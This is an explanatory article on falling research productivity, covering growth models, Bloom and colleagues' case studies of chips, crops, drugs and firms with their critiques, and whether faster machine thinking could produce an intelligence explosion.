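# Diminishing research productivity, and whether faster progress produces greater intelligence

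## Research productivity, faster progress and greater intelligence

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a unit of research effort yields. Economists have estimated it for computer chips, crops, medicines, companies and whole economies. They mostly find that it is falling, meaning that a given rate of improvement takes many more researchers to maintain now than it did fifty years ago. Philosophers and computer scientists have separately considered what would happen if machines did the research, especially research on better machines. Some of these writers expect progress to accelerate until machines far surpass human intelligence. Sceptics answer that each further improvement will take more effort than the last, or that thinking faster does not by itself enable a mind to think anything new. These two objections often appear together, but they are separate claims that need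 different evidence.

### The growth identity and its terms

The economics starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth equals the number of researchers times research productivity, because research productivity is defined as growth per researcher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses this equation to split long-run growth into those two factors. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved. This calculation doesn't show why productivity fell, and it is only as good as the measures of progress and effort used.

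For a single technology, progress is the growth rate of some physical quantity, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. For a whole economy, the usual measure is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3% in a year and extra workers and machines account for two points of that, TFP has grown by 1%. Because TFP is a residual, it reflects more than inventions. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that it also rises when people and capital move to where they produce more. He roughly estimates that this accounts for 0.3 points of the 1.3% annual growth in American TFP since the 1950s.

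Economists use the word "idea" in a special sense. In the working paper that preceded the 2020 article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) choose the unit so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth, which means that one idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage on average. If plant breeders add two bushels per acre every year, the yield grows by 2% when it is 100 bushels per acre, but by only 1% when it reaches 200. The breeders' annual output is then the same as before in bushels, but half as large in ideas. Bloom and colleagues concede this point and remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

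Measuring research effort also requires a convention. A headcount leaves out equipment and counts a brilliant scientist the same as a mediocre one. The usual solution is to divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an "effective number of researchers." A laboratory that spends $50 million a year when the skilled wage is $100,000 has 500 of them. If a field expands by hiring less talented people at lower pay, they add less to the total. Dividing by the wage also adjusts for wage growth. Wages rise as an economy grows, so a research staff of constant size costs more each year. Measured against raw spending, research productivity would appear to fall even if the same number of people kept finding ideas at the same rate.

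### Romer's assumption and the alternative

Modern growth theory rests on the observation that any number of people can use an idea at once. A firm that wants to equip a million workers with computers must buy a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Paul Romer built a model of growth on this property in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces the model, and similar ones by Grossman and Helpman and by Aghion and Howitt, to a bare equation for new ideas. With A for the level of technology and S for research effort, it comes to this:

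growth rate of A = α · S

Here α is a constant equal to research productivity, which is growth divided by S. A constant number of researchers therefore sustains constant exponential growth forever. A government that permanently increases the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the growth rate does too.

That last implication does not fit the twentieth century. Jones (1995) compared the two series for advanced economies and found that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while economic growth rates showed no upward trend. A companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model that is consistent with the record, and Samuel Kortum in 1997 and Paul Segerstrom in 1998 published models with the same central property. Their common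 form is:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S^λ

- A is the level of technology: TFP for an economy, or transistor density for chips.
- S is research effort, in effective researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the scale and depends on the units.
- β (beta) is the diminishing-returns parameter. It governs how much harder the next percentage improvement becomes as A rises. If β is 1, a doubling of A halves the growth that a given staff can produce; if β is 2, it cuts that growth to a quarter. If β is 0, past progress makes no difference.
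- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce twice as much. If λ is one half, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or chase the same result.

Romer's equation is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1.

Economists call the effect behind λ "stepping on toes", and nobody has established its size. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, partly because their wage-based measure already gives less weight to less talented recruits. They also note that λ may depend on how fast a field expands. A field that doubled its staff within a year would probably duplicate more work than one that took twenty years.

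Many papers write the same model using φ (phi), equal to 1 − β, and measure the absolute amount added to A instead of the percentage. This form separates two situations that the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" covers. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help later researchers, so a constant staff adds more each year in absolute terms, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate. When β is above 1, earlier discoveries hinder later research, and a constant staff adds less each year even in absolute terms. The plant breeders' steady two bushels correspond to β = 1, the boundary between the two situations.

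### What steady growth requires

Suppose that technology grows at a constant rate g_A and research effort at a constant rate g_S. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well. On the right, the term A^(−β) shrinks at a rate of β·g_A a year, while S^λ grows at λ·g_S. The two cancel only if β·g_A = λ·g_S, which gives

g_A = λ · g_S / β

The long-run pace of technological progress depends on how fast the research workforce grows, not on its size. A subsidy that makes the workforce permanently larger, without making it grow faster forever, speeds up progress only for a while. Growth then returns to its old rate, but technology remains at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research and write as r, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

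The share of people doing research cannot rise forever, so in the long run the formula ties growth to population growth. Jones shows that the past few decades have been far from that long run. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, he attributes about one percentage point of annual American growth since the 1950s to new ideas. Roughly 0.7 points of that came from a rising share of people doing research, and only about 0.3 from a larger workforce. If this is even roughly right, most of the growth from new ideas depended on an increase that must eventually stop.

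Some economists kept the assumption of constant research productivity. In the late 1990s, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others proposed that a growing economy spreads its researchers over a growing number of products. The total number of researchers rises, but the number working on each product stays the same, and so does the rate at which each product improves. If so, national figures are misleading, and only data on individual products can show whether research productivity has fallen. Jones objected that this result depends on a coincidence, because the number of products must grow in exact proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly than that, economic growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, improvement within each product fades away and long-run growth depends on population again. Still, the proposal shifted the debate to evidence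 about particular products, which Bloom and colleagues then examined.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, research effort grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2. The formula gives technological growth of 1 × 4% / 2, or 2% a year. Effort doubles about every 17 years and technology about every 35. Under Romer's assumption, the same growth in effort would raise technological growth from 2% to 4% a year after 17 years and to 8% after 35.

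If research effort stops rising, and the number and ability of researchers stay the same, A continues to increase but its growth slows, because each percentage increase is harder than the one before. With β at 2 and a starting rate of 2%, growth after t years is 2% / (1 + 0.04t).

| Years since effort stopped rising | Growth rate | Level of technology | Level if effort had kept rising |
|---|---|---|---|
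| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 75 | 0.5% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 175 | 0.25% | 2.8 | 33 |

In this example, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The decline is so gradual that someone who watched for only five or ten years might think it was temporary.

A sudden increase in research effort has the opposite effect. If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then goes on growing at 4%, technological growth jumps to 4%, falls to 3% after about ten years and drifts back towards 2%. Technology ends up about 41% above the path it would have followed. How long the faster growth lasts depends heavily on β. Jones calculates that growth of 2% takes 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, roughly the case-study value for the American economy, and 203 years if β is 0.2, roughly the value for computer chips. In a field with a low β, growth can therefore resemble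 that in Romer's model for longer than a researcher's career.

The example also shows why falling research productivity does not by itself mean slowing progress. While effort was growing, research productivity fell by 4% a year, halving every 17 years, but technology still advanced at a steady 2% a year. Progress slowed after effort levelled off, even though research productivity was then falling more slowly, taking 25 years to halve and declining more slowly still after that.

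A steep fall in research productivity also doesn't show that ideas in a field are unusually hard to find. During steady growth, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever the value of β. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen sharply in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research enormously and so reached harder ideas quickly. To learn how fast ideas get harder to find, one has to compare the fall in research productivity with the progress made over the same period, as β does.

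### Speed gains and qualitative gains

So far, "faster" has described progress in a field. Chip density or crop yields may rise by a larger percentage each year only because more people work on them, without any individual thinking faster. A mind makes a speed gain when it goes through the same steps in less time or with fewer resources. It makes a qualitative gain when it becomes able to do something it could not previously have done in any practical amount of time.

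Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that outperform people, makes a similar distinction. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, while a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and need not be faster at other tasks. Bostrom adds collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller minds that does well on work that can be split into parts. Adding minds doesn't always help as much as speeding up one mind. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. This difference is one reason λ can fall below 1 in the growth equation.

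How much extra speed helps depends heavily on the task, which Hutter (2012) illustrates with two games in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and a player who knows it gains nothing from thinking a million times faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no feasible computer could complete the search, so a faster machine can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. The benefit also depends on whether the mind's surroundings speed up with it. Hutter observes that if a mind and everything around it speed up together, their interactions do not change. If only the mind speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation, and its decisions should improve until it has extracted what it can from the available information.

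The line between the two sorts of gain is thus not sharp, as Hutter acknowledges. The definition above depends on what is "practicable". Suppose a calculation would take a certain machine 10,000 years, and a successor that follows the same steps 3.65 million times faster finishes it in a day. Only the speed has changed, yet the successor can do something that was out of reach before, so by that definition the speed gain has brought a qualitative gain with it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. That is a reasonable way to keep the terms apart in a philosophical argument, but it leaves open the practical question of which tasks can be solved with more thinking.

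### The intelligence explosion

The statistician Good (1965) gave the classic account of machines that improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

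Chalmers fills in a step of the argument. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than the best that people could design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, but it doesn't establish how large the improvements will be. Each machine might surpass its maker by less than its maker surpassed the one before, and such a series can rise forever without getting far. Good offered a guess, without a calculation, when replying to the objection that there is no point in building a machine as clever as a person when people are so easy to produce. He wrote that if one could build such a machine at all, then twice the money would fairly probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

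Good's definition concerns the range and level of what a machine can do, not its speed. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a vast number of things in parallel, as the cortex does with its billions of neurons. He was not certain of this, because a computer with reliable parts might need fewer operations than a brain.

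A related argument does depend on speed. Chalmers traces it to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years, and once machines as capable as human engineers do the design work, it doubles every two years of the machines' time. Two calendar years after the handover, the machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would cut the series short. He calls the process a speed explosion and holds that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, so either could happen without the other.

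The speed argument relies on Romer's assumption, because it requires every doubling to take the same two years of thought, however many came before. This amounts to setting β to 0. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the machines' growing speed would only just offset the increase, and doublings would still arrive every two years. Which case AI research resembles has to be judged from estimates of the returns to AI software research.

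### Two claims that do not stand or fall together

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen often make two claims that are easy to mistake for one. The first is that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, or in the terms used above, that β is greater than 0. The second is that speeding up thought, research or the release of AI models does not by itself produce minds or systems that can do new kinds of things.

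A chess program that works by looking ahead shows how faster processing can bring new abilities even as progress gets harder. Each additional move of foresight multiplies the number of positions the program must examine, so each step requires far more computing than the last. Yet with a fast enough processor, the same program will find, within the time allowed for a game, a winning combination it would otherwise have missed. Conversely, if a team of constant size doubled the speed of a pocket calculator every two years indefinitely, progress would never get harder, but the calculator would never become able to translate a letter.

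*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that faster thinking does not by itself produce greater intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still cannot play chess. It makes a separate argument about diminishing returns in AI systems. Walsh was sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

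The two questions also need different evidence. Records of research spending and crop yields can help estimate β, but they don't show whether a mind gains new abilities from thinking faster. An experiment that gives one AI model more time on a problem provides some evidence about that, but not about how much research it would take to invent the next model.

The claims are connected in one way, through research into better minds. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, though they are directly suited to different tasks. A mind that was merely fast could spend its extra time on this research, so speed would produce new abilities indirectly. How soon it did so would depend on whether automated researchers could add to research effort faster than ideas became harder to find. The answer depends heavily on the parameters.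 Suppose research requires only thinking, λ is 1, and effort rises a thousandfold and stays there. Technology would eventually stand about 32 times higher than it otherwise would have if β is 2, and a million times higher if β is one half.

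## Case studies that compare progress with research effort

How much a surge of research effort improves a technology depends on β, the rate at which research productivity falls as the technology improves. Bloom and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure that fall, in a 2017 working paper and a revised article in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. For each technology, they chose a measure of progress and calculated research effort by dividing the total research spending aimed at that progress by the skilled wage. If Romer was right that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, progress divided by effort should stay level over the decades, but it fell in nearly every case.

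### The whole economy and the product-variety objection

The working paper starts with the United States as a whole. It measures progress by average TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s, and effort by national investment in "intellectual property products", mainly research and development but also software, music, books and films. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Most of that fall came from the growth in effort, since TFP growth dropped by less than half. The decline paused in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than effort rose. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) quotes the published article's conclusion that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

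National figures could not settle whether research productivity was falling, because a growing economy may spread its researchers over more products. Young, Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos, Peter Thompson, Peter Howitt and others raised this objection. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on 10 products, and later has 10,000 working on 100. Each product still has 100 researchers and improves as fast as before. The national ratio of growth to research effort has fallen by 90%, although no team has become less productive.

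Data on individual products avoid this problem but would miss growth that comes from new products. Research productivity might fall within every existing product while people keep growth going by inventing new ones, as they did when they moved from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues reply that the national figures already cover the extreme case, in which all growth comes from new products. The right comparison would then be between national growth and the total number of researchers, and that ratio fell 41-fold.

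They concede that the productivity of research into new products could have stayed constant if all the additional researchers had worked on improving old products. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people inventing new products stays fixed as the population grows.

### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is steady growth of about 35% a year, the figure Bloom and colleagues used for the whole period. To measure effort, they collected the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they estimated the relevant part of the budget from the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

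Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because Bloom and colleagues held growth in chip density constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year in the working paper. The published article also gives the 18-fold figure. Under Romer's assumption, chip density should have been growing 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research one counts. In the working paper, the fall is 8-fold under the narrowest definition of relevant research across the industry and 26-fold under the broadest. Counting only Intel's research budget gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Omitting Fairchild and other early leaders that later faded would also exaggerate the fall, because it would understate early research effort.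 In the published article, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by TFP growth in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011, instead of by transistor counts. This gave falls of between 5-fold and 13-fold, so research productivity fell by either measure, though by different amounts.

### Crop yields

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat as growth in the average American yield per acre planted, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The working paper uses two measures of research effort for each crop. One covers only breeding and genetic modification, and the other adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

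| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | fell 19-fold | 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold | 2-fold | fell 3.8-fold |

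Of the eight measures of research productivity, only the broad measure for cotton, which includes crop protection, rose. The figures imply that cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, while growth in corn yields had more than halved. Cotton research expanded so little under the broad measure that faster yield growth outweighed it, but it expanded much more under the narrow measure, so research productivity fell.

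Yields also depend on what farmers do and on the land they plant. In the published article, Bloom and colleagues consider whether farmers had moved onto poorer land, which would have hidden some of the breeders' progress. They note that the acreage of some crops had shrunk, and that land quality would have had to decline at an implausible and ever-increasing rate to explain the result. They chose yield per acre over yield per farmer because machinery such as tractors can raise yield per farmer without any improvement in seeds.

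### New drugs

For medicines, the working paper measures progress by the number of new molecular entities, or new drugs, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year, rather than by a percentage increase. An industry that won approval for 25 drugs every year with a constant research staff would therefore show no decline in research productivity. The fall in this series does not depend on the disputed decision to measure ideas in percentages.

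According to the published article, as quoted by Conversable Economist, research effort rose 9-fold while research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered enough to reduce the overall fall to 5-fold by 2014. The working paper gives the same figures, with a starting date of 1970. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a simple count of drugs gives minor and major drugs equal weight.

*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, by Scannell, reviews a longer series that Scannell and colleagues published in 2012. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues called the trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with the name reversed. The figures exaggerate the fall because they aren't adjusted for the rise in researchers'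 real wages.

Drug researchers' tools improved enormously over the same 60 years. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than Moore's law, and laboratories could screen far more compounds. Scannell argues that these gains did little for the hardest step, predicting whether a compound will work in patients. An animal or cell model that ranks compounds nearly as human trials would is generally worth more than the ability to test tens or hundreds of times as many. Good models for bacterial infections and high blood pressure led to effective drugs. Once the patents expired, cheap generics left little profit in searching for better drugs, so companies turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor.

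On this account, returns to drug research can fall even when ideas are no harder to find. An excellent new antibiotic might be as easy to discover as ever, but it would have to compete with very cheap generics. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.

The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Annual drug approvals had fluctuated between 20 and 30 and have since roughly doubled, though Scannell describes the recovery in productivity as modest compared with the earlier fall. Genetic methods helped researchers identify which patients have some diseases, often rare ones with a simple genetic cause, and so build better models of those diseases. Each new drug also has fewer eligible patients than before, so part of the recovery in drugs per dollar comes from a shift towards medicines that help fewer people.

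### Deaths from cancer and heart disease

A count of lives saved comes closer to what medical research is for. American life expectancy at birth has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so Bloom and colleagues again measured progress in absolute terms, using this formula:

years of life saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × years of life lost per death × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

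As an invented example, if cancer causes a quarter of all deaths, each cancer death shortens a life by 10 years and the cancer death rate falls by 4%, the gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. Figures for research spending on individual diseases are hard to obtain, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by counting papers in PubMed, a database of medical publications. It counts all papers on a disease and, separately, those reporting clinical trials.

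Between 1975 and 2006, years of life saved per trial fell 4.8-fold for all cancers and 23-fold for breast cancer. For heart disease they fell 25-fold between 1968 and 2011. Years of life saved per paper of any kind fell less, by 1.2-fold for all cancers, 8-fold for breast cancer and 5-fold for heart disease.

Cancer research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. Each cancer trial in 1985 saved more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people, but each in 2006 saved only slightly more than one. Years of life saved from heart disease rose and fell several times without a large overall trend, while research grew throughout. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first and harder only later. A single β estimated over the whole period would hide such a reversal, and forecasts that use a β estimated only from a young field could be badly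 wrong.

The number of papers is also a doubtful measure of effort. In the data from *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024), medical publications grew fastest in China, by about 225%, and there are signs that the typical quality of medical research other than trials may be falling. If the average paper now represents less serious work than it once did, counting all papers overstates the growth of effort and therefore the fall in productivity.

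### Companies

Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded American companies that reported research spending, because chips, crops and medicines might be unusual, and growth in the number of firms could hide constant research productivity within each one. They began with 15,128 firms and kept those with enough data in at least two consecutive decades between 1980 and 2015. They used growth in a company's sales, market value, employment and sales per employee as signs of new ideas.

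Research productivity measured by sales fell by a factor of 3.9 among the 1,712 firms with two decades of data, 9.2 among the 469 with three, and 40 among the 149 with four. Averaged over all the measures, it fell by about 9% a year. Firms varied widely. Depending on the sample, research productivity rose in 12% to 22% of them and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5%.

The firm-level evidence is weaker than the case studies. A company's sales can grow because of a merger, a fashion or a rival's collapse. The main sample also excludes any decade in which a firm's measured growth was negative, on the grounds that innovation does not cause a company to shrink. Including these cases, by treating very low growth as 1% and trimming the highest growth rates to match, reduced the three-decade fall in research productivity from 9.2-fold to 6-fold.

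The sample may also favour companies that have recently done well. Scannell warns that drug companies enter datasets after a lucky discovery draws attention to them, and that their results then drift back towards the average. Listed firms in other industries may show the same pattern, since companies often go public while growing fast. If so, their growth per researcher would fall as they aged even if ideas were not getting harder to find.

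In the published article, Bloom and colleagues added census data on American manufacturers, which are not limited to firms listed on the stock market. Research productivity in these data fell by 7.8% a year. It fell by 6% a year when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing research spending by a wage, so the wage calculation cannot explain most of the decline. Later work extends the comparison to a much wider set of American firms.

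### Why chips have a low β

Chips have a much lower β than the economy as a whole, even though their research productivity fell faster. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

| Working-paper estimates (2017) | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
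|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | about −5% | 3.4 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

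Research productivity fell almost as fast each year in the economy as a whole as it did in chips, but it fell far more with each doubling of TFP than with each doubling of chip density. With β at 0.2, each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by about 13%. Density doubled more than 20 times between 1971 and 2014, so these reductions compounded to a roughly 18-fold fall. With β at 3.4, a single doubling of TFP cuts research productivity by about 90%, but TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double.

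Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept investing heavily in chip research, even as its productivity fell, because demand from many other industries made it worth paying for.

Comparing these values of β requires treating a doubling of transistor density as equivalent to a doubling of TFP. This is questionable because a user whose computer has twice as many transistors does not necessarily get twice as much done. The low β shows that engineers could keep doubling density with modest increases in effort, but not that the benefits to users grew equally fast.

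### China, Germany and Japan

Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated parts of the analysis in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, using company data from China and Germany covering three decades. They found that research productivity fell by 5.2% a year in Germany, halving every 13 years, and by 23.8% a year in China, halving every three years.

Chinese research spending grew by 21.9% a year in the first two decades of this century, so most of the fall in China's research productivity reflects the expansion of research, as in chips. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *More R&D, less growth?*, attribute the decline partly to diminishing returns from catching up with foreign technology. They also point to government programmes that directed research towards self-sufficiency and national security. A company that copies existing technology will find less to copy as it closes the gap, whether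 or not new discoveries are getting harder for the leaders. The Chinese figures are therefore poor evidence about how hard it is to find ideas that are new to the world.

In Japan, by contrast, research productivity fell almost entirely because growth slowed. Miyagawa's *Declining R&D efficiency* reports that annual TFP growth in Japanese manufacturing dropped from 1.80% in 2000–10 to 0.85% in 2010–18, while wage-adjusted research effort rose by less than 5%. Research productivity, measured as growth divided by effort, therefore fell by about 55%. Because TFP depends on more than research, Miyagawa also counted patents. Patents per unit of effort in 2006–15 were 56% of their level in 1996–2005.

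An earlier Japanese study, *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency* (Miyagawa and Ishikawa, 2019), compared industries over two decades and found that a direct measure of research efficiency fell in the second decade in many advanced countries. But the paper's Japanese-language summary, *研究開発の効率性は低下しているか?* ("Is the efficiency of R&D declining?"), concludes that no evidence shows a marked decline in Japan, because the direct estimates for the later decade were not significantly lower. The later essay's stronger conclusion rests on more recent data and simpler comparisons, so the finding is less securely replicated in Japan than in Germany.

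### What the ratio can show about causes

The case studies are strong evidence against Romer's assumption, and only an unusual kind of measurement error would overturn them. Conversable Economist lists several possible gaps in the data, including free internet services, whose benefits GDP largely misses. But understating growth by one percentage point every year would not remove the downward trend. Bloom and colleagues note in the published article that research effort typically grew by 5% to 7% a year, doubling every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often.

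There is much less evidence about why the ratio fell. Research productivity is a residual, like TFP, so anything that makes research less effective lowers it. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may spend more on "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have left applied researchers with less to build on. Regulators may also demand more evidence than they used to, which would raise the cost of each drug without making drugs harder to discover. The estimates of β are calculated as if advancing technology caused the whole fall. If defensive research or regulation caused part of it, the true β is lower, and a change of policy might recover some of the lost productivity.

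Duplicated research is another possible cause. In a robustness check, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 3/4, so that doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by only about 1.7. The annual fall in research productivity then shrinks from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips, and it shrinks to about 4% for the whole economy. The measure based on all cancer papers changes from a fall to a slight rise. Applying their formula for β to the smaller falls gives about 0.15 for chips and 2.7 for the economy.

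The returns to research, r, are less sensitive to this choice. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, whatever the value of λ. For chips, r is about 5. For the economy, it is about a third, based on TFP growth of 1.5% and effort growth of 4.3%.

These figures come from periods when research effort grew gradually, at a rate that companies and governments chose. They tended to spend more where they expected progress to be valuable, as in chips, so the historical ratio between progress and effort does not show how much an extra researcher would have achieved. None of these fields went through an overnight thousandfold increase in researchers, which would probably cause more duplicated work than gradual growth did.

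## Disputes over how to count ideas and researchers

Each case study divides a measure of progress by a measure of effort, and critics have challenged both. Changing the unit of progress can turn a fall in research productivity into a rise, while changing the measure of effort mostly affects the size of the fall.

### Percentages or fixed amounts

Bloom and colleagues usually count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that nothing about chips, crops or medicines requires this unit. Some chip ideas fit it. If engineers shrink every transistor's area by 10%, about 11% more transistors fit on a chip, however many it held before. Other ideas, such as a thinner alloy for one surface, might add a fixed number of transistors. You can't tell from transistor counts alone which kind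 engineers were finding, because a steady flow of percentage improvements and an accelerating flow of fixed ones can produce the same growth.

The two units give opposite results for chips. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of transistors on a chip grew 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort rose 18-fold.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 | 18 |
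| Growth in transistors per year | 35% | 35% |
| Percentage growth per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% (an 18-fold fall) |
| Transistors added per year, relative to 1971 | 1 | 1,155,546 |
| Transistors added per unit of effort, relative to 1971 | 1 | 64,197 (a 64,197-fold rise) |

Both results follow from the same growth equation. Percentage growth per researcher is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology. The absolute gain per researcher is the percentage gain multiplied by A, so it is proportional to A^(1−β). With β at 0.2 and A up 1.16 million-fold, the equation gives a 16-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher and a 71,000-fold rise in absolute gain, close to the figures in the table. The choice of unit determines whether "ideas are getting harder to find" is a fair description, but it doesn't affect how many researchers the next doubling of density will take.

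For crops, the choice of unit changes the size of the fall in research productivity but rarely its direction. Guzey and colleagues observe that yields grew along roughly straight lines, which makes a fixed number of bushels at least as natural a unit as a percentage. Since yields about doubled, counting in bushels roughly halves each fall, from 52-fold to about 26-fold for corn-seed research and from 3.8-fold to about 1.9-fold for cotton-seed research. Cotton with crop protection is still the only case where productivity rose, as it did in percentage terms.

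Crop yields are an imperfect measure of ideas, whichever unit is used. Weeds and pests evolve resistance, so yields would decline if research stopped. A team that replaces each herbicide as it fails may be as inventive as ever while yields stay flat. In that case, growth has become harder to achieve, though ideas may be no harder to find.

### The medical cases and the authors' reply

For deaths from disease, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage gains. Guzey and colleagues call this switch inconsistent. Their deeper objection is that if researchers choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, measured output will always be roughly constant, so research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises. They add that if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and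 2006.

The switch had little effect on the result. American life expectancy rose by only about 8% between 1975 and 2006, so a percentage measure would have made each fall in research productivity slightly larger. The 2017 working paper justifies the switch partly by noting that life expectancy among women in the longest-lived country has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

A less visible inconsistency has a larger effect on the medical figures. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use survival after diagnosis, which leaves out the benefit of preventing cases. For heart disease, they use the death rate in the whole population aged 55 to 64, which includes that benefit. Guzey and colleagues found a comment in the paper's code explaining the difference. The overall death rate from breast cancer had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because fewer people were dying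 of other causes first, so the programmer switched to survival rates. That is a sensible reason, but the programmer made the change after seeing the results, and the cancer and heart disease figures are not comparable as a result.

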